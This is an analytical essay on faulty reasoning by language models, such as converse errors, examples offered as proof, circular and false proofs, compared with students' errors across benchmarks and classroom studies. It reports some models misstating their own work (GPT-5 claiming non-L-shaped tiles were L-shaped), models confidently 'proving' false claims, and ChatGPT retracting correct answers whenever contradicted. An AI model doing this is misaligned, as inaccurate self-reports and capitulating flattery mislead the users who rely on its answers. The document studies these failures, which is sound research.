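An argument's form doesn't always determine whether it is a mistake. In another of Sun and Saparov's tasks, the model is told that all dalpists are brown, rainy and liquid, and that Jerry has all three properties. The correct answer is that Jerry is a dalpist. This has the same form as "6 is even, so 6 is a multiple of 4", but it is correct here because the task is to find a good explanation, not a proof. Jerry could still be something else with those properties. Similarly, wet ground is evidence of rain but doesn't prove it.

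An argument of this kind becomes an error when someone presents it as conclusive, as in "True, because every multiple of 4 is even".

Definitions are another difficult case because mathematicians write "a number is even if it is divisible by 2" when they mean "if and only if". A justification can use such a definition in either direction, but a reader who takes "if" literally would see the reverse direction as a converse error.

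### One example offered as proof

The faulty argument here is "a has both P and Q, so everything with P has Q". No list of such examples can prove a claim about every number.

Sometimes, though, one example contains a whole proof. The justification "12 is 4 × 3, which is 2 × (2 × 3)" mentions only one number, but it proves that every multiple of 4 is even, because replacing the 3 with any whole number k gives 4k = 2(2k). The example "8 is 2 × 4, which is 4 × 2" does not prove the false statement that every even number is a multiple of 4. Replacing the second factor with m gives 2m = 4(m/2), and m/2 is a whole number only when m is even, which is true for 8, where m is 4.

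Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!*, studied how models use examples when they judge mathematical statements. Their benchmark, CounterMATH, has 1,216 statements from university textbooks on counterexamples, and a model has to decide whether each is true or false and give its reasoning. GPT-4o then picked out any examples in the reply and compared them with the textbook's. These are some of the results, for models of about 2024:

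| Model | Verdict score | Replies that used an example | Replies with an example like the textbook's |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60.1 | 55.8% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 41.8 | 76.6% | 41.6% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 31.0 | 26.5% | 0.7% |

The verdict score is the average of two F1 scores, one for "true" and one for "false". If a fraction t of the statements is true, a program that always answers "true" scores t / (1 + t). Most of the statements are true, so that program would score between 33 and 50 out of 100. Most of the 22 open models scored below 33.

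Qwen2.5-Math-72B gave an example like the textbook's about twice as often as GPT-4o did, but its verdicts were much worse, so finding a relevant example and reaching the right verdict seem to be partly separate skills. CounterMATH doesn't measure whether the example was enough to justify the verdict. A reply that wrongly treated one example as proof of a claim about every case would still count as using an example. An example that differs from the textbook's may also still be right, since a false claim can have many counterexamples.

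### Failing to find a counterexample

A model may also write "True, I can't find a counterexample". How much this is worth depends on the search. Suppose a search finds a counterexample with probability d if one exists. A search that comes up empty then multiplies the odds that the statement is true by

1 / (1 − d)

Someone who tests the divisibility statement only on 4, 8 and 12 has d = 0 and learns nothing about whether it is true, but testing 2, the first even number, refutes it.

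Sinha and colleagues measured something close to d for computer programs. They took 324 faulty programs submitted to programming contests in 2024 and early 2025. A model received each problem and faulty program, and had to write code that would produce an input on which the program failed. The researchers checked the input by running both the faulty program and a correct one on it. They had already removed 58 programs that random testing could break within a minute, and 21 with deliberately planted faults.

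The best result was 9.3%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, even though the model could also see a correct program in that test. Letting models run code and see the results didn't raise any of them above 9%. The researchers estimated from o3-mini's contest rating that it could solve about 49% of the same problems from scratch.

With d = 0.093, an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only 1.10, which raises a 50% probability to about 52%. The faulty programs were unusually hard to break (half had passed at least 17 tests), so d would be higher for ordinary mistakes. The models are also old, and newer ones may search much better.

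### Proofs of false statements

One way to collect bad justifications is to ask models to prove false statements. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and used GPT-5-mini to turn each into a plausible false claim. A past medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then reviewed and refined the claims. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real.

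The table gives the percentage of false statements that a model "proved". The last two columns cover only problems that originally asked for a proof, and separate those where the model could prove the original, true statement from those where it couldn't.

| Model | All problems | Original proved | Original not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
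| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.5 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

Most models accepted false statements more often when they couldn't solve the original problem. But GPT-5 still "proved" about a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it could prove.

The instruction to prove the statement also matters. Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. This result shows only that the model attempted the proofs, though at one point they describe it as correctly disproving the statements. When they told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check a statement before proving it, its rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 percentage points.

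Newer models do better on a harder test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which uses claims that newly published research has refuted, such as disproved conjectures. Models are prompted to try to prove each claim. A reply gets 3 points for identifying the claim as false, 2 for saying that it changed the claim or couldn't prove it, 1 for changing the claim without saying so, and 0 for presenting a proof of the original claim. If the changed claim contradicts the original, the reply gets at most 1 point. The table shows the scores as percentages of the maximum.

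| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3 | 82.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2 | 49.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

A model that always declined would score 66.7%, so any model that scored lower must sometimes have presented a proof of the false claim or of an altered one. Proving the converse is one way of proving an altered claim, because the converse is a different claim from the one in the question.

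Another model, GPT-6 Astra, never presented a proof of a false claim in its 168 replies to the August questions. It identified the claim as false in 77 replies. In the other 91, it found no refutation, but it said that it couldn't prove the claim and didn't conclude that the claim was true.

The fall from GPT-5's 28.5% to zero doesn't reflect progress alone, because "try to prove" makes it easier to decline than "prove". But models regularly presented false proofs when BrokenArXiv began in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored close to the maximum on that first version. Neither benchmark records whether a bad proof argues for the converse, relies on an example, assumes its conclusion or invents a fact. Both also differ from a true-or-false question in that the user supplies the verdict instead of the model.

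### Repeating the statement

Restating a claim ("S, therefore S") is the simplest way of begging the question, a fallacy Liu and colleagues often found in GPT-3.5's reasoning. A circular argument can also have more than one step. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who argues that the Bible is true because it is the word of God, and relies on the Bible to show that God exists.

Sun and Saparov give an example of restatement. A model had to explain several observations, including that a character called Shirley was a "borpin". The model's list of explanations included "Shirley is a borpin". The expected explanation was the general rule that every "gwompant" is a borpin, which accounts for Shirley and others.

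Explaining a statement by unpacking a definition can look circular without being so. Consider two justifications for the true statement that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2:

- "Because multiples of 4 are even."
- "Because 4k = 2(2k)."

If we replace each term with its definition, the statement becomes "if n = 4k for some whole number k, then n = 2m for some whole number m". The justification "Multiples of 4 are even" becomes the same sentence, so it adds nothing. The equation 4k = 2(2k) also follows from the definitions, but it supplies the missing number, m = 2k, which a reader who doubts the statement can check.

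This test is harder to apply when the statement is a definition. "Every even number is divisible by 2, because 'even' means divisible by 2" repeats itself once "even" is replaced with its definition. It is still a good answer for someone who didn't know what "even" meant, and no deeper reason exists. Whether it begs the question depends on what the person asking was unsure about.

### A proof that assumes its conclusion

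Circular reasoning can be harder to spot in a longer proof. CMS Notes gives an example in which ChatGPT had to prove a true theorem, that a finite lattice is distributive if every join-irreducible element is join-prime. An element is join-irreducible if it isn't the join of smaller elements. It is join-prime if, whenever it lies below y ∨ z, it also lies below y or below z.

ChatGPT's proof went like this:

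1. Write x as a join of join-irreducible elements, x = a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₙ.
2. Then x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₙ) ∧ (y ∨ z).
3. If aᵢ ≤ y ∨ z, then aᵢ ≤ y or aᵢ ≤ z, because aᵢ is join-prime.
4. Thus x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z).

The first three steps are correct, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. To use step 3 this way, the proof would have to split the right-hand side of step 2 into (a₁ ∧ (y ∨ z)) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ (y ∨ z)). Only a distributive lattice guarantees this split, and the proof is supposed to establish distributivity.

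The proof can be repaired by splitting x ∧ (y ∨ z) instead of x. Any join-irreducible element p below x ∧ (y ∨ z) lies below both x and y ∨ z. Since p is join-prime, it lies below y or z, and therefore below x ∧ y or x ∧ z. Every element of a finite lattice is the join of the join-irreducible elements below it, so x ∧ (y ∨ z) ≤ (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z). The opposite inequality holds in every lattice, so the two sides are equal.

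CMS Notes calls the original proof circular, but ChatGPT never wrote down the step that assumes distributivity. The proof could also be called incomplete, though the obvious way to fill the gap is to assume the conclusion. It is often hard to tell from the text which of these problems a proof has. A grader who checked only the conclusion would notice neither, because the theorem is true.

### Measuring what a justification adds

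Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, devised an automatic score that can detect restatement. They first combine the question and the answer into a sentence that gives no reason. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer "refrigerator", the sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then measure how much the justification adds to that sentence:

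REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the answer, r is the justification and b is the sentence without a reason. The trained language model g estimates the probability of y from r and b, and a second trained model, g′, estimates it from b alone.

Suppose g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.6. If adding the justification raises this to 0.9, REV is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. If the justification repeats b and the probability stays at 0.6, REV is 0. If the probability falls to 0.3, REV is about −0.69, meaning the justification counts against the answer.

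Chen and colleagues compared REV with two older measures on common-sense questions. The older measures gave high scores to sentences like the one about mushrooms, because such sentences contain the answer, which makes it easy to predict. REV gave them low scores, as expected from the way it is constructed.

However, the sentence b already contains the answer, so a perfect g′ would always assign that answer a probability of 1, and no justification could score above 0. REV works only if g′ has some trouble recovering the answer from b.

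REV also measures whether a justification makes an answer easier to predict, not whether the answer follows from it. Chen and colleagues point out that REV can be positive for a wrong answer. "True, because every multiple of 4 is even" could well score above 0, since it adds a fact that seems to favour "true". REV is therefore better suited to finding restatements than converse errors.

### Is "fallacy" the right word?

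Calling these answers fallacies suggests that the model was trying to reason correctly and failed. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to using the term for base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. This training rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. Good textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that writes a wrong answer may be continuing such a passage.

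They tested 13 base models on pairs of prompts like these:

- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,"
- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,"

A simple copying rule can complete both kinds of prompt by choosing the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that followed it. When the prompt repeats that Ann had lunch, the rule gives "Sam made dinner", which is valid. When the prompt repeats that Sam made dinner, the rule gives "Ann had lunch", which affirms the consequent. The researchers used 7,600 prompts of each kind, and most of the models usually gave the ending that the rule predicts for both. When models gave a different ending, it was often a muddled one such as "Ann had dinner" rather than a more logical one.

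This is good evidence that the models weren't distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones. But the prompt about Sam's dinner is a little unfair, because it leaves no natural, valid conclusion about Ann after "Therefore,". The experiment also measured only outputs, so it doesn't show that the models used the copying rule.

The objection seems right about the models but not about the arguments. An argument from "if Q then P" to "if P then Q" is invalid no matter who wrote it or why. A textbook that prints one as a warning contains a fallacy, although its author made no mistake. Similarly, a base model's text can contain a converse error without showing that the model tried to reason and failed.

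Chan and colleagues don't extend the objection to models trained to follow instructions, because that training favours correct answers. ChatGPT and the models that Petrov and colleagues tested had this training, so it is fair to count their false proofs as failures. GPT-6 Astra's results on BrokenArXiv also suggest that learning to continue text doesn't make such failures unavoidable.

Even so, training a model to give correct answers isn't the same as training it to give valid arguments. Some developers reward a model when its final answer is correct. If the question were whether the lattice theorem is true, ChatGPT's circular proof and the repaired one would get the same reward.

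## How far the errors resemble those of students

A teacher who reads a model's answer "True, because every multiple of 4 is even" has probably seen a student write much the same thing. Judging whether the model went wrong for the same reasons as the student requires some idea of why students make such mistakes.

### Students who answer first and reason afterwards

Many psychologists explain human reasoning with dual-process theories, which distinguish a fast, automatic process from a slow, deliberate one. Kryjevskaia, Heron and Heckler (2021), in *Intuitive or rational?*, illustrate the difference with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The 10-cent answer comes from the fast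 process. People may then use the slow process to check that answer, but they may also not use it at all, or use it to find reasons to keep the answer.

The article describes post-hoc rationalization, or looking for reasons to keep an answer, in physics students. In one problem, two identical boxes rest on surfaces of different roughness while equal horizontal forces pull on them. Neither box moves, so friction must balance the pull on each and is therefore equal for both. Many students answer that friction is greater on the rougher surface, often citing the formula F = μN, where μ depends on the roughness and N is the force of the surface on the box. For a box at rest, though, that formula gives only the most friction the surface could supply before the box slips. One student mentioned the correct argument, that friction is the same "because neither box moves", but rejected it because the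 formula seemed to show otherwise.

A student who didn't know the physics might give the same answer. To rule that out, Kryjevskaia, Stetzer and colleagues (2020), in *Designing research-based instructional materials that leverage dual-process theories of reasoning*, used pairs of questions that require the same principle. In one, a block weighing 50 newtons rests on a table that pushes up with 30 newtons, so a rod glued to the block must supply the other 20, upward. In the other, a magnet weighing 10 newtons stays in place on a refrigerator while a hand pushes it up with 6, so friction must supply the other 4, also upward. Of the students who got the block question right, only about a third got the magnet question right. Most of those who got it wrong said that friction points down because it must "oppose" the hand.

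This shows that students can know the right principle and not use it. It is weaker evidence that they chose an answer and then looked for reasons, because the researchers saw only the finished answers. A student who believes that friction always opposes a push would reach the answer "down" by ordinary reasoning from a false premise. The researchers also acknowledge that the magnet question contains more distractions.

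Mays, Stetzer and Lindsey (2021), in *Supporting student construction of alternative lines of reasoning*, tried to change students' answers. The students saw a graph of two cars' positions over time and had to say when the cars had the same speed. The speeds are equal when the two curves are equally steep, but a common mistake is to choose the point where the curves cross, when the cars are in the same place. Of 198 students who had already shown they could read speed from such a graph, 33 (17%) got this question wrong.

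Each student then used a list of true statements to build one argument for the right answer and another for the common wrong one, and answered the question again. Eighteen of the 33 switched to the right answer. The reported statistics imply that two students switched the other way, which left 9% wrong. The students received full credit whatever they answered, so they had no marks to gain by guessing. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without building the arguments, and the list included the most important fact, that velocity is the slope of the graph. Some of the improvement may come from considering the question again or from that hint.

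In a related experiment, summarized on the University of Maine's website, giving students more information that pointed to the right answer made little difference. Information that counted against their first idea changed many answers, but only among students who had the relevant knowledge. We would expect this if students tend to keep their first answer until something refutes it.

### The same logic questions for students and ChatGPT

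The most direct comparison of logical errors is *Acting Humanly*, a study from Brazil. Oliveira, Martins and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 12 exercises that 247 computing students had answered on the first day of a logic course, in 2023 and early 2024. The task in each exercise was to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of statements.

The four exercises with the highest student error rates appear below in shortened form. Each involves either affirming the consequent or a related mistake, denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P". The correct answer to all four is "no".

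| Statements | Does this follow? | Students wrong | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the dollar rose, prices rose. Prices rose. | The dollar rose. | 63% | Wrong | Right |
| If the dollar rose, prices rose. The dollar didn't rise. | Prices didn't rise. | 49% | Wrong | Right |
| If the dollar or oil rose, inflation rose. Neither the dollar nor oil rose. | Inflation didn't rise. | 66% | Wrong | Wrong |
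| If the dollar rose, prices rose. If it didn't, I bought more food. Prices rose. | I didn't buy more food. | 62% | Wrong | Wrong |

GPT-3.5 got five of the 12 exercises wrong, including all four of these. Five random mistakes would include all four about 1% of the time, so the overlap with the students' errors is probably not a coincidence. GPT-4's only two mistakes are also in the table.

But the overlap has simpler explanations than shared reasoning. A tendency to answer "yes" would produce mistakes on all four questions. So would reading "if" as "if and only if", because all four conclusions follow on that reading. Random guessing would also produce an error rate of about 49%. The students wrote only "yes" or "no", so nobody knows why they chose their answers, and Oliveira and colleagues say only that students "possibly" committed the two fallacies.

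The models wrote out their reasons, and one of GPT-4's answers looks unlike a beginner's. On the inflation question, it opened with "Yes" and translated the statements into symbols, writing R for "inflation increases". It correctly explained that, because neither the dollar nor oil had risen, the conditional was true "regardless of the value of R". That means inflation may or may not have risen, so the answer should be "no". But GPT-4 then wrote that R "cannot be true". A student who needed a beginners' logic course would be unlikely to write the first half of this answer.

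### Exams graded blind

Graders may judge an answer differently if they know that a chatbot wrote it. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, avoided this by copying ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam paper and submitting it with those of about 200 students at the University of Tübingen. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 20.5 out of 40, just above the pass mark of 20, while the students averaged 23.9. GPT-4 later scored 24, but its graders knew that it had written the answers.

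ChatGPT and the students had similar total scores but different weak areas. ChatGPT got full marks on an exercise about dynamic programming, a method of building a solution from smaller subproblems, which students tended to struggle with. It did badly when it had to carry out a standard algorithm and draw the result, which was among the easiest work for the students.

In the graded paper, ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict followed by a false proof. The exercise was to prove or disprove a claim about networks whose links have weights. The claim was that if only one set of links connects all the points with the lowest total weight, then for any division of the points into two groups, one link between the groups has a lower weight than all the others between them. ChatGPT wrote "The statement is true" and added a long proof, which the grader gave 1 point out of 4.

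Three points in a row, a–b–c, refute the claim if each link has weight 1. Connecting the points takes both links, so only one set of links connects them with the lowest total weight. But if b is in one group and a and c are in the other, both links run between the groups and have equal weight. In its proof, ChatGPT assumes two links of equal weight that start at points u and x in the same group, and then picks a point outside that group on the path from u to x. In this example u and x are both b, so no such point exists.

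Another answer on the same paper contradicts itself. The question was whether it still makes sense to look for a shortest path when the costs belong to the points instead of the links. ChatGPT replied that this was "not meaningful", but then explained that it can be done by giving each link the combined cost of the points at its two ends and running a standard algorithm. That method works because it counts the start and end points once and every point between them twice, so the cheapest route stays the cheapest.

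In Bordt and von Luxburg's exam, an observer in the grading room saw no sign that anyone had noticed anything unusual about ChatGPT's paper. Bordt and von Luxburg say some of ChatGPT's answers were strange, but some students' answers made little more sense. They report marks but not types of mistake, so we can't tell how many students gave the same false proof as ChatGPT.

Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with harder material in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*. Third-year students at ETH Zurich had two weeks for each of two take-home exams, in which they had to design algorithms and prove them correct. The researchers added answers from two 2024 OpenAI models, choosing the best of three attempts at each exercise.

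| | First exam | Second exam |
|---|---|---|
| Student submissions | 134 | 122 |
| Pass mark | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 56% |
| o1-preview | 62% | 92% |

On the second score, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did better than 58% of the students. Graders noted unjustified claims in GPT-4o's answers to seven of the eight exercises and in o1-preview's answers to three.

Afterwards, the researchers told the graders which answers had come from the models. One grader had been suspicious, but all the others said they couldn't tell those answers from students' work even then. This evidence of resemblance is weakened because the researchers had removed the most obvious signs, such as repeated questions, excessive headings and notes on the model's own thinking. The graders also said that confident but invalid arguments were especially slow to mark, because they had to find a way to disprove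 each one.

### Classroom studies without a student group

Two other 2023 studies tested ChatGPT on undergraduate material, but neither tested students for comparison. Joshi, Ataullah and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in the Classroom*, gave ChatGPT questions from university computer science exams. It answered 49 of 65 true-or-false questions correctly, or 75%. Twenty of the 65 were questions on operating systems that also asked for a justification, and ChatGPT got 15 of those fully right and one partly right.

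Joshi and colleagues also found that, on questions where more than one option could be correct, most of ChatGPT's wrong answers came with a correct explanation that led to the right options, but ChatGPT selected different ones. They don't report how many answers were like this or how often students do the same.

Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches (2023), in *ChatGPT may excel in States Medical Licensing Examination but falters*, tried ChatGPT on linear algebra. One question asked for the solutions of three equations:

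x − y + z = 0
2x + 2y − z = 0
x − y − z = 0

ChatGPT derived x = y, then z = 4x, and then y = 5x. All three equations are correct, and together they imply that x, y and z are 0. But ChatGPT contradicted them by concluding that x could be anything and that the equations had infinitely many solutions. The paper says that any average first-year student could solve the problem, which is plausible, but it didn't test this.

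In *ChatGPT and AI Enhancing Undergrad Math*, Kawski reports on two and a half years of using ChatGPT's faulty proofs in class at Arizona State University. Kawski finds that ChatGPT often makes the same mistakes as the students. For example, both confuse necessary with sufficient conditions, which amounts to the converse error. Both also offer single examples as proof of general claims and conclude that something is impossible because they tried and failed to do it.

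These are an experienced teacher's impressions, without counts, but they include a newer model. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, it gave a reasonably correct answer to a tiling problem that earlier versions had failed to solve. The problem is to cover a square board that has one square missing, using L-shaped tiles of three squares each. But the layout GPT-5 gave to support its answer included pieces that were not L-shaped, although its reply to Kawski stated that they all were.

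### A comparison with models of late 2025

The most detailed recent comparison used a physics test that no model could have seen in training. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion, 30 times each, and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento. Many of the questions included hand-drawn pictures.

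| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning switched on | 85–86% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning switched off | 73% |
| Students | 62% |

The models' mistakes mostly came from misreading the pictures, not from bad physics. In one question, a drone flies at right angles to the path of a boat. About 84% of students correctly worked out the drone's speed as seen from the boat. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, misread the directions in the drawing and gave the same wrong answer all 30 times.

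GPT-5.2 also tended to choose different wrong answers from the students. It made mistakes on 11 questions. On four of them, its most common wrong option was also the students' most common one, but it chose that option at most 20% of the time. On the other seven, it chose its most common wrong option more often, and that option was never the students' most common one.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in at least 17 of 630 answers, choosing an option that didn't follow from its own explanation. Twelve of these answers were about a pendulum in free fall. The model wrongly reasoned that the pendulum would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option. It correctly chose circular motion in the other 18 runs of that question and in every run with reasoning on. Gemini 3 Flash, which had reasoning on throughout, never contradicted itself in this way.

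Tufino and colleagues emphasise that each model's answers to a question clustered on one or two options, while the students' answers were more spread out. They take this as a sign that the errors have different origins. But they compared 267 students who each answered once with one model that answered 30 times. If the students disagreed with one another, their answers would be widely spread even if no student ever wavered. It would be fairer to compare one model with one student who answers 30 times, or the students with hundreds of different models. Tufino and colleagues list this difference in sampling among the study's limits, as well as the difference in language, since the students took the test in Italian and the models in English. The kinds of mistakes are better evidence of different origins than the spread is, since few students would misread the drone picture.

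### Do similar errors have similar causes?

The argument from resemblance goes like this:

1. Models make errors that look like students' errors.
2. Errors that look alike have similar causes.
3. Therefore models reason as students do.

The models' errors resemble those of students in some of the logic exercises and in many of the faulty proofs in Kawski's classes. But people more easily notice errors they have seen students make. Oliveira and colleagues examined the models' answers only to questions that students had found hard, and they do not discuss GPT-3.5's fifth mistake. Researchers in Tübingen and Trento looked at whole exams and found that the models failed at things most students could do.

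The claim that similar errors have similar causes is much less well supported. It fails even among students, since a wrong "yes" on a logic exercise could come from a guess, a misreading of "if" or a real belief that the argument is valid. Models could also make the error by imitation. Kawski points out that ChatGPT's mistakes also resemble those in informal solutions posted online, and a model that learned from such text could reproduce a student's mistake without anything like the student's confusion.

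ChatGPT seems to have been imitating a familiar solution when it worked on the tiling problem. It kept trying to colour the board in three colours, which is useful for straight tiles of three squares but nearly useless for L-shaped ones. Kawski suspects that the version with straight tiles was in its training data. Students also borrow methods from familiar problems, as the physics students did when they applied a friction formula where it didn't belong. But copying can't explain every error. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 equals 13 × 745, which probably no student has ever written.

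Rewards for guessing may cause errors in both students and models. In the Tübingen exam, a correct multiple-choice answer earned half a point and a wrong one lost no points, so a student who didn't know the answer could only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests of language models also encourage guessing in the models that developers tune to pass them. But a student who guesses in an exam can still admit ignorance to a friend afterwards, while a model may have acquired a general habit of guessing that persists in conversations nobody is scoring. Guessing for marks also can't explain the students' mistakes about the two cars, because those students got full credit for any answer.

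Another difference appears when a question is repeated. Bagno and colleagues asked GPT-4 several times, in the same session, whether every invertible matrix has linearly independent rows, which is true. It first gave a sound answer, then a vague one, and finally apologized for its "error" and said that the statement was false. A student might also waver, but would usually remember having just answered the question and would want a reason to change. None of these studies asked students the same question many times, so we don't know how much a single student's answers vary.

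Students and models do look alike in failing to use knowledge that they show when tested separately. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in a new session, and most students who could balance the forces on a block failed to do so for a magnet. The tests differ somewhat, however, because GPT-4 had to judge the same claim it had made, while the students had to apply a principle to a different object.

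When a model withdraws a claim after being challenged in the same conversation, that doesn't show that it has recognized its mistake. ChatGPT told Bagno and colleagues that a set of four polynomials was a basis of a five-dimensional space, and supplied a proof. A basis of such a space always has five elements. Asked separately, ChatGPT correctly stated the dimension and agreed that all bases of a space are the same size. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction, it withdrew its claim, as a student who finally saw the problem might. But Joshi and colleagues found that ChatGPT apologized and changed its answer whenever they contradicted it, even if the answer had been right.

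A better test of whether students and models make errors for the same reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether both respond in the same way. To some extent they do. Students improved after building arguments for two competing answers, and GPT-5.2 stopped making its pendulum mistake when it could reason at length. These results support the modest claim that both can give an answer they would have rejected after more work.

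Similar errors don't show that models and students skip the working for the same reason. Dual-process theories say that people skip it partly to save effort. A model that has to answer immediately isn't saving effort, because it has no chance to write out any working. GPT-5.2's score on the drone question also stayed near zero with more reasoning, although most students had no trouble with that question. The evidence so far supports comparing particular errors, but not the general conclusion that models reason as students do.

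### What a teacher can infer from a contradictory answer

Suppose a teacher asks a student whether every number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, and the student writes, "True, 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4." The teacher can credit the student with knowing the relevant fact about 6. The most likely problems are a slip of the pen, a misreading of the question or a failure to see that one exception refutes a claim about every number. A second question can help the teacher tell which it is. If the student also writes "True" about "Every odd number is prime" and then mentions 9, a slip becomes less likely, and the teacher has a good reason to explain what "every" means.

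This works because the same person, with much the same beliefs, answers both questions. It can still mislead, because the student may have guessed, and an explanation given afterwards may be a rationalization.

A model that writes the same sentence makes the same logical error and deserves the same mark. The sentence shows that the model can produce the fact about 6 in that context, but not that it has a lasting misconception about the word "every", since the next run might begin with "False". To check for one, a teacher would have to ask the question many times in new conversations, vary the wording and include true statements as well as false ones, in case the model favours "true".

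Asking a student why they wrote "true" is more useful than asking the model. The model may produce a new justification or an apology, and a challenge may make it give up even a correct answer. A neutral question about 6 in a new conversation is a better check, because the conversation contains neither the original verdict nor a hint that something is wrong.

Teachers also use mistakes to predict what else a student can do. A student who can't do the easiest exercises will probably struggle with the hardest, but ChatGPT failed some of the easiest exercises in Tübingen and got full marks on one that students found hard. Tufino and colleagues likewise conclude that a question's difficulty for students doesn't predict whether a chatbot will get it right. A contradictory answer to a simple question is therefore a poor guide to what else a model can do.

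## Whether writing the reasons first or training for agreement removes the mismatch

Asking for the reasons before the verdict has had mixed results. It should solve the problem if models contradict themselves because they have to give a verdict before working anything out. In the 2023 snowballing experiment, adding "Let's think step by step" prevented most wrong verdicts. But when Liu and colleagues counted contradictory answers, neither reasons first nor verdict first was consistently better.

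The ideal test would change only whether the reasons or the verdict comes first, and count how often the reasons fail to support the verdict. Most studies count wrong verdicts instead. Fewer wrong verdicts suggest that the model is using its reasons, but a model can still give a correct verdict after reasons that support the opposite one.

### Changing the order

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) reports a contradiction in a fairly recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning switched off. The question was again whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash.

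The model answered correctly in all 100 trials when a ten-line prompt told it to describe the situation and the task before recommending anything. Jo then put the same instruction into a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching app, which also told the model to "Lead with specifics". The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version of this prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames the instructions that made the model state its conclusion first. That fits the contradictory reply, but the long prompt also gave the model a job applicant's identity and many other rules, and no trial removed only the instructions about order.

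Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, showed two small models a picture and a sentence and asked whether the picture supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The two prompts differed only in whether the answer or the explanation came first. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Picture supports the sentence: reasons first / answer first | Picture conflicts with it: reasons first / answer first |
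|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.3 / 81.7 | 79.2 / 52.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.3 / 67.2 | 62.4 / 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 83.4 / 87.1 | 87.4 / 88.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after training | 80.5 / 83.4 | 83.5 / 86.4 |

Writing the reasons first helped Qwen a lot with false sentences, but it made LLaVA worse. After the researchers trained both models on answers with explanations, in both orders, answering first worked slightly better throughout. Reason-first replies were also harder for the scoring program to read, which may have lowered some of their scores, especially before training.

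The order matters much more in arithmetic than in checking factual claims. Yu and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, fell by up to 67% on arithmetic when it had to answer first. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) found little difference on factual claims. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 72.5% with reasons first and 69.7% with the verdict first, and Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% and 89.5% respectively. Qwen3-8B reasoned privately before both kinds of reply, so the order of the visible reply could hardly have mattered. LLaMA didn't, but the prompt supplied the evidence for each claim, so it may have needed little written reasoning to reach a verdict.

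Comparing a model's verdicts in the two orders is also a weak check on whether they are right. In another of Liang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption, and it nearly always chose the first. When the second picture was correct, its answers agreed across the two orders 98.7% of the time but were right only 0.8% of the time. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) found that models prompted to compare their answers from both orders almost always accepted them when both were wrong in the same way.

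Writing reasons may still be better than writing none. *CLEV* (2025) used older models to judge other models' answers as true or false. When the judges gave only a verdict, 13% of their verdicts changed on a second run. Their agreement with human judges was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 when they had to explain first.

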